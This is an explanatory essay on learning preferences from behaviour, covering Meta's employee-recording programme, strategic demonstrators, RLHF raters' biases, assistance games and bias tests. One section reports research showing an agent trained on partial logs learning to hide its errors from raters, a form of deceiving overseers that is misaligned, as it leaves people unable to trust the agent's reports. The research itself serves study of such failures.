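Economists distinguish two ways a principal can lack information about an agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* describes them as hidden action, where the principal can't observe whether the agent's actions serve her interests, and hidden information, where she can't fully assess the agent's abilities or characteristics before hiring. A recording of the clerk's screen would show whether the clerk opened page two, but not that the clerk collects air miles.

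In April 2026 Meta began making such recordings on a large scale. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes software on US employees' computers that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative and said its purpose was to improve the company's models at things they did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Harvey's *Leaked Audio Reveals Why Meta Tracked Employees Before Layoffs* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling staff that AI "learns from watching really smart people do things".

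Many employees objected. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, they asked how Meta would avoid capturing health and financial information, since the software could observe them using Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told one employee there was no way to opt out on a work laptop. In the same week, Meta announced it would lay off 10% of its workforce. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the programme, and that some feared the recordings would help build systems that could replace them.

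Meta first made concessions, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions, according to RTÉ's *Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports that the company suspended the programme on 22 June.

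It is unclear whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings, so the episode provides no evidence about what a model learns from them. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* reports that Bosworth told staff in July that a review had indicated no employee data was used in AI training, and that any restart would be voluntary. The programme was still suspended in September, and Business Standard wrote that Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether any of it went into training.

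The programme's stated purpose was mostly to learn how to operate software, which is less exposed to the employee's private interests than learning what to aim for. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the right action would change if the principal changed. A clerk who picks Boston from a list of airports demonstrates a skill useful to any manager who wants to go to Boston. Whether the clerk should then pick airline A depends on what the particular manager wants. The recording shows both actions as clicks on a menu.

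The effort term can affect even demonstrations of a skill. For example, an employee might tick a box to confirm they have read a document they never opened. This demonstrates the fastest way to complete the form and saves the employee a few minutes, but the employer may have wanted someone to read the document.

Bosworth also described a more ambitious goal, in which agents do most of the work and employees direct and review it. According to Khaleej Times, he wanted the agents to detect when employees had stepped in and to learn from it. An intervention is evidence of what the employee considers a bad result, so an agent could use it to learn which results to aim for. But an employee might correct an agent because its work would harm the company, or because it would create extra work for the employee's own team. To interpret the correction, the agent would need to know how far the principal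 shares the employee's reason.

The principal's identity is also uncertain. Meta wanted agents that help "people complete everyday tasks", so the principal might be a future user who has never met the employees, or Meta itself. *Relative Principals* lists both the companies behind a system and the people it affects as possible principals, and the recorded employees were also among the people affected.

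An employee who fears being replaced, and knows that software is recording every click, has a reason to work differently. None of these reports shows that anyone at Meta tried to mislead the software. But the possibility is a problem that the clerk's old bookings didn't have, because the clerk made them before anyone planned to learn from them.

### Demonstrators who exaggerate

People sometimes change their behaviour to help an observer, as teachers do, but they can also change it to steer the observer towards their own interests. Researchers have studied this steering mainly in settings where one system serves several people, each of whom is both a demonstrator and a principal.

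An assistance game is a model in which a human and a system work together towards a goal that only the human knows at the start. With one human, both parties want the same outcome, so the human has no reason to mislead the system. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different reward functions, and a second paper with the same main title (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) develops it further. In the extended model, the system tries to maximise a combination of everyone's rewards, usually their sum, while each person cares only about their own, so a person may gain by misrepresenting what they want.

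Gibbard's theorem, a result from the theory of voting, implies that designers can't remove this incentive without severe restrictions. A demonstration works like a ballot, because the system turns everyone's demonstrations into a single course of action. Fickinger and colleagues call a procedure straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. On a broad range of possible preferences, the theorem allows only two kinds of straightforward procedure, or a random mixture of them:

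- procedures that can lead to only two possible outcomes
- procedures in which one person alone determines the outcome, or the odds of each outcome

Neither is much use for a system that is supposed to consider several people's interests across many possible actions.

The methods that match feature averages are particularly easy to manipulate. When maximum entropy IRL learns from N people's pooled demonstrations, it fits a policy whose feature averages equal the average across those people:

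policy's average = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

Here f₁ is the feature total in the first person's demonstration, and so on. If person i wants the policy's average to be m, the best demonstration is the one that comes closest to

fᵢ = N × m − (sum of everyone else's totals)

Suppose two managers share the booking software, which averages their demonstrations. One wants 20% of flights to be in the morning and the other wants 50%. If both demonstrate honestly, the software books 35% in the morning. But the second manager can choose morning flights 80% of the time, which brings the average to exactly 50%. The first manager can respond by never choosing a morning flight, and the second by always choosing one. The software then still books 50%, which is what the second manager wants but not the first. The demonstrations now make both managers' preferences look more extreme than they are.

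Fickinger and colleagues prove that calculating a misleading demonstration takes polynomial time, so the difficulty grows manageably with the size of the task. The complexity of real tasks may therefore not prevent people from doing it. In a small simulated world, a program found such demonstrations very quickly. The calculation requires knowing what the other people will demonstrate, but a person who knows only roughly what the others want can still exaggerate in the right direction.

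Exaggerating a preference doesn't always help the demonstrator. Fickinger and colleagues simulated a person who valued two features of a grid about equally and was indifferent to a third. When the other demonstrator wanted only the first feature, an honest demonstration was best for the simulated person, but when the other wanted only the third, a misleading path served the simulated person better. An observer therefore can't tell how far to trust a demonstration without considering who else was demonstrating and what the demonstrator expected them to do.

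In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from messages on Twitter. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its conversation. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the extreme content of the pranksters' messages and partly to their number. The users demonstrating how Tay should talk knew that it was learning from them, and they wanted to be entertained, whereas Microsoft mainly wanted Tay to imitate a normal person.

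### Making demonstrations costly to falsify

Fickinger and colleagues propose using demonstrations that have real consequences for the people who give them. A manager who must take the flights chosen during training pays for an exaggeration with early mornings. Each person then tries to maximise

w × (reward from the demonstration) + (reward from what the system does later)

where w is how much the demonstration's direct consequences matter to them compared with the system's later behaviour.

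For a single choice among options worth whole numbers of points from 0 to M, honesty is always best if w is greater than M. A person who demonstrates a worse option loses at least 1 point, which counts w times, and can gain at most M points from the system's later behaviour. If the values needn't be whole numbers, w has to exceed M divided by the smallest gap between the best option and a worse one, so w must be very large when a worse option is almost as good as the best one.

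Smaller consequences for demonstrators also reduce their incentive to mislead the system. Suppose three people each demonstrate one of three options, and the system adopts the most popular, breaking ties at random. One person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have each demonstrated a different one of the options this person likes less. An honest demonstration leads to a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while demonstrating the second-best option secures 0.4, a gain of about 0.07. But if the person also has to live with the demonstrated option, and this matters as much as the system's later behaviour, they lose 0.1 by misleading the system, which outweighs the gain. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, across all possible values that add up to 1, the proportion that give a person reason to mislead the system in this way falls from a third to a ninth.

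The remedy works best when people demonstrate a lot and the system acts little, but most designers want the opposite. Fickinger and colleagues note that the weight on demonstrations grows with their number and shrinks with the number of times the system acts. If two managers demonstrate for a month and the software then books their flights for ten years, the demonstrations account for less than a hundredth of what is at stake.

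Giving the demonstrator a real stake in each choice also doesn't help when the demonstrator is a delegate. The clerk already has a stake, because every flight with A earns the clerk miles. The bookings are honest evidence of what the clerk wants, but the manager still loses 0.8 on each one. Removing the clerk's stake would remove the private benefit, but it would also make it easier for the clerk to choose flights just to influence what the software learns.

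### What strategyproof training gives up

Similar incentives arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare a model's outputs and engineers train the model on a reward learned from those comparisons. Buening and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing RLHF methods, including those designed to represent a variety of views, let raters steer the model by misreporting their preferences. In the worst case, one strategic rater can cause arbitrarily large harm to the group's total welfare.

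Their solution replaces averages with medians. It estimates each rater's reward parameters separately, takes the median of each parameter and then chooses a policy cautiously to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose three managers want 20%, 50% and 60% of flights to be in the morning. With averaging, the software books 43%, and the third manager can raise this to 57% by claiming to want 100%. With the median, it books 50% whether or not they exaggerate. The third manager could change the result only by claiming to want less than 50%, which would move it further from the 60% they want.

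However, a median ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose two managers would each gain 1 point from a morning flight and the third would lose 10 because of a school run. A median rule books the morning flight, and the group loses 8 points overall. A rule that added up the stated gains and losses would avoid this, but any manager could then get their way by claiming a large enough loss.

Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof RLHF method must, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, such a method might achieve only a tenth of the welfare that the best policy would give them. Their own method is only approximately strategyproof, but it approaches the best policy as the number of raters and the amount of data increase, provided the data cover the relevant policies well enough.

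These guarantees measure welfare by the raters' own preferences, so they treat the raters as the principals. But companies often pay raters to judge outputs on behalf of users.

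## Raters' comparisons as evidence of what users want

RLHF infers preferences from behaviour too. A rater reads two answers to the same request and clicks on the one they judge better. The click is the observed behaviour, so the rater is the demonstrator. The principals are the people who will use the finished model and, on some views, the company that sells it.

### From clicks to scores

To train a reward model on these clicks, engineers apply the Boltzmann rule to two options, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

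P(x over y) = exp(β r(x)) / (exp(β r(x)) + exp(β r(y)))

Here r(x) is the score of answer x. When β is 1 and one answer scores 1 point higher than the other, a rater picks it 73% of the time. The fitted scores are those that make the recorded clicks most probable.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, one of its early models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gave 36 comparisons. The raters whose work trained the model agreed with one another 73% of the time.

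That level of agreement has at least two explanations. The raters may all want the same thing, with each picking the better answer 84% of the time. Or they may make no mistakes but want different things, so that on each pair 84% prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. In both cases, two raters chosen at random would agree on about 73% of pairs. The formula treats the minority's choices as noise, which is right only in the first case.

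### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who judge an AI agent without seeing everything it did. In the main example, the agent installs software and the rater reads only a log. Installing a driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then try to install a second package, which gains 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also keep error messages out of the log, which raises the loss from a failure to 6 points. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure.

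The table gives average values for two cases. In case 1, the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. In case 2, the installation works one time in ten, and the rater puts that chance at 90%.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | Case 1: real value | Case 1: value to the rater's eye | Case 2: real value | Case 2: value to the rater's eye |
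|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries the package and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the package and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

RLHF trains the agent to do whatever looks best to the rater. In case 1, that means hiding errors. With these values, hiding errors looks better than logging them unless the rater puts the probability of a hidden failure above 83%. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors like this deceptive inflation, which they define as behaviour that makes the rater overestimate the results more than the best policy would and also looks better to the rater. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

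In case 2, the agent should stop, but stopping leaves no output in the log, and this rater suspects that missing output means a hidden error. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible error shows that it hid nothing. This is called overjustification: the agent corrects the rater's underestimate of its performance but gets worse results. Lang and colleagues prove that if the log depends only on what happened, and RLHF selects a policy worse than the best one, that policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

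RLHF rewards the agent for any behaviour that improves the rater's impression, so what the rater doesn't see can affect what the agent learns to do. A clerk who relies on outdated baggage charges also chooses on a false belief, but nobody is training the airline to exploit that mistake.

If engineers know what a rater will infer from each log, they can include those beliefs in the formula for the rater's choices. In four tests with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The corrected version failed in case 1 because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Even an observer with a perfect model of the rater can therefore learn only the average value of the two possibilities from comparisons.

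### Judging decisions or outcomes

When raters compare clips of behaviour, the usual model assumes that they favour the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by the regret of a clip:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

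V\*(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the value if the first action is a. The chance that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

Suppose a robot loses a point for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The reward in each clip totals −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. But the second clip has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first clip.

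Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who watched an agent make deliveries on a grid with coins, roadblocks and sheep. The regret model predicted their choices better than the usual model did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies.

Judgements of decisions can also be more informative than judgements of outcomes. Suppose a bet has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points, and declining is worth 0. Someone who judges outcomes without error ranks winning above declining and declining above losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11, so you can't tell from their comparisons whether the bet is worth taking. Someone who judges decisions prefers a clip of the bet when the prize is 11, even if the clip shows a loss, and prefers a clip of declining when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons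 of this second kind always identify the optimal policies, whereas comparisons of total reward sometimes don't.

The regret model requires raters to recognise a good decision when they see one, which is doubtful in a task they don't understand well.

Engineers usually treat a language model's whole answer as a single step. Suppose a user asks for flights to London. One answer lists flights to Heathrow, and the other asks which airport the user prefers. A rater who judges what the user has received so far would pick the list, but one who considers how the conversation will continue might pick the question. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge decisions and engineers interpret their choices as judgements of reward. The fitted scores then represent how far each action falls short of the best one. This needn't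 change which actions rank best in the original setting, but the scores already include the actions' consequences in that setting, so they may mislead in a new setting.

### What raters believe about the system

Regret is calculated as if the system will act perfectly after the clip ends, but raters may expect less of it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for an unsteady one. The paper's model therefore replaces the perfect driver in the regret formula with the driver the rater imagines.

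Training can go wrong when raters have mistaken beliefs about the system's abilities. Suppose a rater's estimate of one action's value differs by δ from the estimate that would lead to the best achievable policy. Dandekar and colleagues prove that the trained policy then loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in value. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, an error of 1 point could reduce the policy's value by up to 10 points. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps without error and that the system can learn a separate action for every state.

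They also trained a simulated agent on a small grid with cliffs. When the agent never moved at random, a rater who knew this produced a policy worth 7.92 points on average, while one who expected random moves half the time produced a policy worth 3.47. When the agent did move at random half the time, the accurate belief was again the best, at −7.36 points against −8.45 for a rater who expected perfection. But when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, a rater who expected perfection produced a better policy than one with the accurate belief, at 3.11 points against 1.47.

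Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real raters. They showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

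A crash video might simply make people nervous about driving, so the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn and had GPT-4 rate the replies. People who had seen the crash expressed less confidence in the car, which suggests the video changed their beliefs about it, though general nervousness may have contributed.

A rater who clicks on the cautious clip may therefore like careful driving or may doubt this car's competence. If the reason was doubt, the click no longer reflects what the rater wants once the car improves, and a reward model trained on it as a preference for caution will keep a competent car driving slowly.

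### A separate beta for each answer

Many raters may also make the same mistake. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If most raters choose the wrong answer, the Bradley-Terry model gives that answer the higher score.

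Ghosal and colleagues fitted one β to each kind of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set one for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ and the steepness k control how quickly β falls as D rises. When β is near 0, the rater's choice has almost no influence on the scores. D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so the choice of a rater who avoids the bias still counts almost fully.

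This method can ignore a click but can't treat it as evidence for the opposite preference. If there are three biased clicks for every correct one, the correct answer scores higher only if the β for correct clicks is more than three times the β for biased ones.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to elicit 29 types of bias. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four.

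| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| After training with a fixed β | about 1.7% |
| After training with a β for each comparison | 67.6% |

With five biased clicks for every correct one, the new method still reached 53.5%. On a smaller set with 21 test questions, it scored 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for a fixed β, but its advantage over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

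The results depended heavily on the language model that estimated D. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct estimates that were systematically in the wrong direction.

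No real raters took part, and the benchmarks specify in advance which answer is unbiased. Most requests to a chatbot have no such standard. A model that treats a rater's preference for confident answers as a bias relies on a normative assumption about what the rater really wants. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but defend the method by arguing that it targets only biases that psychologists have documented over many years.

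### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

A rater who sees everything and makes no mistakes may still prefer a different response than the user would. For InstructGPT, most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96% of the data was in English. The raters were contractors who had to guess what a customer wanted from the written request and skip requests that were too unclear. OpenAI selected these contractors partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups.

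The company also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to give priority to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A change of instructions could therefore change which answer the same rater chose for the same customer. Each choice reflected the rater's own taste, the company's policy and a guess about the customer, but the reward model received only the choice. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, and not with human values in general.

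InstructGPT's developers checked whether the model had merely learned the habits of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of new raters 69.6% of the time, slightly less than the 72.4% for raters they had trained on. A separate team of contractors also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did.

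These results suggest that one contractor can stand in for another reasonably well. But the new contractors came from the same hiring firms as the old ones, and neither test included the customers who had written the requests. A direct test would be to ask each customer which answer they wanted, much as Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about tweets in their own feeds.

### How pooled comparisons hide disagreement

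Having users rate the answers would remove the guesswork but not the problem of combining their preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an assistant that helps American students apply to college and learns from its customers' ratings. Most of these customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information wastes the time of 80% of students, a loss of 1 point each, and benefits the other 20% by 10 points each. The average gain is 1.2 points per student, but four comparisons in five favour leaving the information out, so the reward model learns to score answers without it higher.

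Siththaranjan and colleagues call family income in this example hidden context, meaning information that affects the comparisons but that the reward model doesn't receive. A rater's identity can be hidden context, and so can the criterion the rater was applying. They prove that when engineers compare all pairs of options equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by a voting rule called the Borda count:

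Borda(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a over b)

The sum runs over all n options, and an option counts as winning half the time against itself. In the numerical example, raters have three options, whose values differ between groups.

| Option | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
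| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks B first, because B beats C in 90% of comparisons and A beats C in only 60%. The fitted scores imply that raters choose B over A about 54% of the time, when only 40% do. Without C in the data, the model would rank A first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the engineers included.

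A different voting rule could select A here, but no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters gain 3 points from an option and half lose 1, for an average of 1. If half gained 1 and half lost 3, the average would be −1. Half the raters choose the option in both cases, so the comparisons look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if raters' values are spread around the average in the same way for every option, the fitted ranking usually matches the ranking by average value. That condition is plausible for small slips of judgement, but not for grant information that a few students badly need.

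### Giving each answer a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the scores for answer a follow a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ is a sign that raters judge the answer differently for reasons missing from the data.

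They tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the type of request wouldn't reveal which criterion applied. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and 77% when it trained only on harmlessness comparisons. The figure fell to 53% when it trained on both, which showed that the method could detect a hidden difference between the comparisons without any information about the two criteria.

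The range of scores can also be used to choose cautiously. The researchers collected 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. The best version of the new method reduced this to 13.4% by judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement depended on this rule, since without it the same version favoured the harmful answer in 32.1% of pairs.

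However, a cautious rule penalises any answer that divides raters, whatever the reason. Even applied to the exact values in the three-option example, it would select C, which nobody values below 2 but which has the lowest average. It would also leave out the grant information. To serve both groups of students, the assistant would need to identify those with low incomes and mention the grants only to them.

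## Teaching, questions and tests in place of passive observation

An assistant that doesn't know whether a student needs information about grants can ask. Similarly, a manager can show the booking software what matters, or answer its questions, instead of leaving it to study the clerk's old bookings. The software can also change the clerk's situation and see how the clerk responds.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

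Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human in an assistance game gains by teaching the robot, even though the game has no explicit rule about teaching. Only the human knows the goal at the start, and a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them.

In one example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

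| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

An expert working alone would make two staples, but the robot would infer from this that staples matter much more, and the person would end up with too many. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 points and gains 4.1. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. IRL usually assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but doing so here would be against the person's interest.

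Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of each run, and the robot then started from a random position and acted alone, using maximum entropy IRL to estimate the rewards. An expert demonstrator simply collected as much reward as possible. A teaching demonstrator chose the path τ with the highest value of

θ · φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

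Here φ(τ) lists the path's feature totals, φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much teaching matters compared with collecting reward. In one run, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. The teacher visited both high-reward areas.

Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching led to lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward function. The differences were far too large to be due to chance (F > 962 on every measure). However, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path, which real teachers don't.

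Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate β, meaning behaviour between random and perfect. A robot learns nothing from a path if it assumes the behaviour is random. If it assumes perfect behaviour, it expects the same path under many different reward functions, so the teacher cannot signal which one is true.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

People don't always teach, even when they know a system is learning from them. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to treat ordinary behaviour as teaching or teaching as ordinary behaviour.

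One example is a robot that knows people may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking somewhere is equally likely to take either, but someone teaching the robot always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees a person take the pavement. If it assumes ordinary walking, the probability that grass is allowed falls to a third. If it assumes teaching, the probability falls to zero. A robot that overlooks teaching is therefore less sure than it could be, while one that wrongly assumes teaching may rule out the truth.

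Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff:

1. With a person who teaches, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that expects ordinary behaviour, because it responds in the best way to what the person is doing.
2. With a robot that expects ordinary behaviour, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, provided that trying to teach never makes things worse.
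3. With a person who behaves ordinarily, a robot that expects this does at least as well as one that expects teaching.

Wrongly assuming teaching therefore comes last, and can't do better than wrongly assuming ordinary behaviour.

They also analysed an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved across coloured grids. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Half the participants knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would receive a bonus based on that person's score. A robot that assumed ordinary behaviour identified the reward function more accurately in both groups than one that assumed people were teaching, although the difference was not significant for the people who were trying to teach.

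The robot that expected teaching performed poorly partly because 30% of the would-be teachers acted more like ordinary players. In simulations, a similar mixture cut its accuracy by ten percentage points, to 90%. That explains only part of the poor performance, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a robot that expects ordinary behaviour can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes, X or Y. At one point X needs a block at the side, while Y can take its next block either at the side or on top. The person wants X and adds a block at the side. If the robot's initial probability for X was b, it rises to at most

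2b / (1 + b)

The robot's probability for X rises from 0.25 to only 0.4, so it builds Y. The person can't prevent this, because putting a block on top would make Y seem even more likely. A robot that expects to be taught infers that someone who wanted Y would have put the block on top to make that clear, so it switches to X.

A robot that responds readily to signals is easier to correct, but it is also more easily misled by behaviour that wasn't meant as a signal. Which of these matters more depends on whether the person is there to notice the mistake. Someone building with the robot may be able to fix a misunderstanding on the next turn. The clerk made the old bookings before there was any software to teach, so the software has no reason to treat them as lessons.

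### An assistant that builds houses

Researchers had mostly studied assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, set in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

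PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, produced assistants that did little. They weren't given the goal, so most of their early changes were wrong, and they learned to leave the blocks alone. The best version built only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action from everything that has happened so far. A search procedure then uses those predictions to evaluate possible sequences of actions. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

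The assistant has to train with a simulated person, so its designers still need a model of human behaviour. Simulated people that maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions badly. Simulated people that copied recordings of five real players predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best assistants trained with a simulated person that combined copying with planning.

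Laidlaw and colleagues then compared three ways of training an assistant, using this improved simulated person.

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | The simulated person's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the person's next action and takes it when confident | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert human helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

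In a study, 16 real players took significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they played alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, partly because raters would find it hard to judge a single move, such as a step to the left. They argue that assistance games avoid the incentive RLHF creates to hide errors from raters, because the reward depends on the true goal rather than on a rater's impression of the result. The reward can depend on the true goal in training because the designers choose the goals and can score the house against the blueprint. The players in the study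 also received their goals from the researchers. The results therefore show that an assistant can work out a precise plan that someone already has, but the study didn't test whether it can design a house that a family would enjoy living in.

### Tests that expose a bias

The Minecraft players could see whether a block matched the blueprint, whereas *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who misread the results of their own choices. In its model, a user repeatedly picks from several options that can succeed or fail, and gradually comes to favour those that seem to succeed most often. The observer sees only the choices.

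Suppose the user has a fixed bias, perceiving a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

uμ + v(1 − μ)

For example, suppose 60% of the manager's trips with airline A go well. The clerk remembers all of these correctly, but also remembers a quarter of the bad trips as good. To the clerk, A seems to go well 70% of the time. An unbiased clerk would have the same impression if 70% of the trips really went well. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two clerks' bookings would follow the same probabilities for any number of trips, so no method that uses only the bookings can reliably do better than guessing at telling the clerks apart. In simulations with 10,000 records of each type, their classifiers were correct about 50% of the time.

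In Biechy and colleagues' model of confirmation bias, the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. Such a user can get stuck on a poor option permanently. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

An observer that can control the results can detect this bias:

1. Pick an option in which the user is already confident.
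2. Make it fail every time.
3. See whether the user gives it up.

Unbiased users soon try something else, while users with a strong confirmation bias carry on because they hardly notice the failures. In simulations that forced users to keep choosing the failing option, 16 rounds were enough for the next choice to identify the type of user about 95% of the time, starting from even odds. When users were free to switch, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced only 9.6 forced failures on average because they switched early. The simulated bias was extreme, however, and biased users registered fewer than one in a thousand forced failures as failures. Weaker biases are harder to detect, and for some the test had not reached the same accuracy after 600 rounds.

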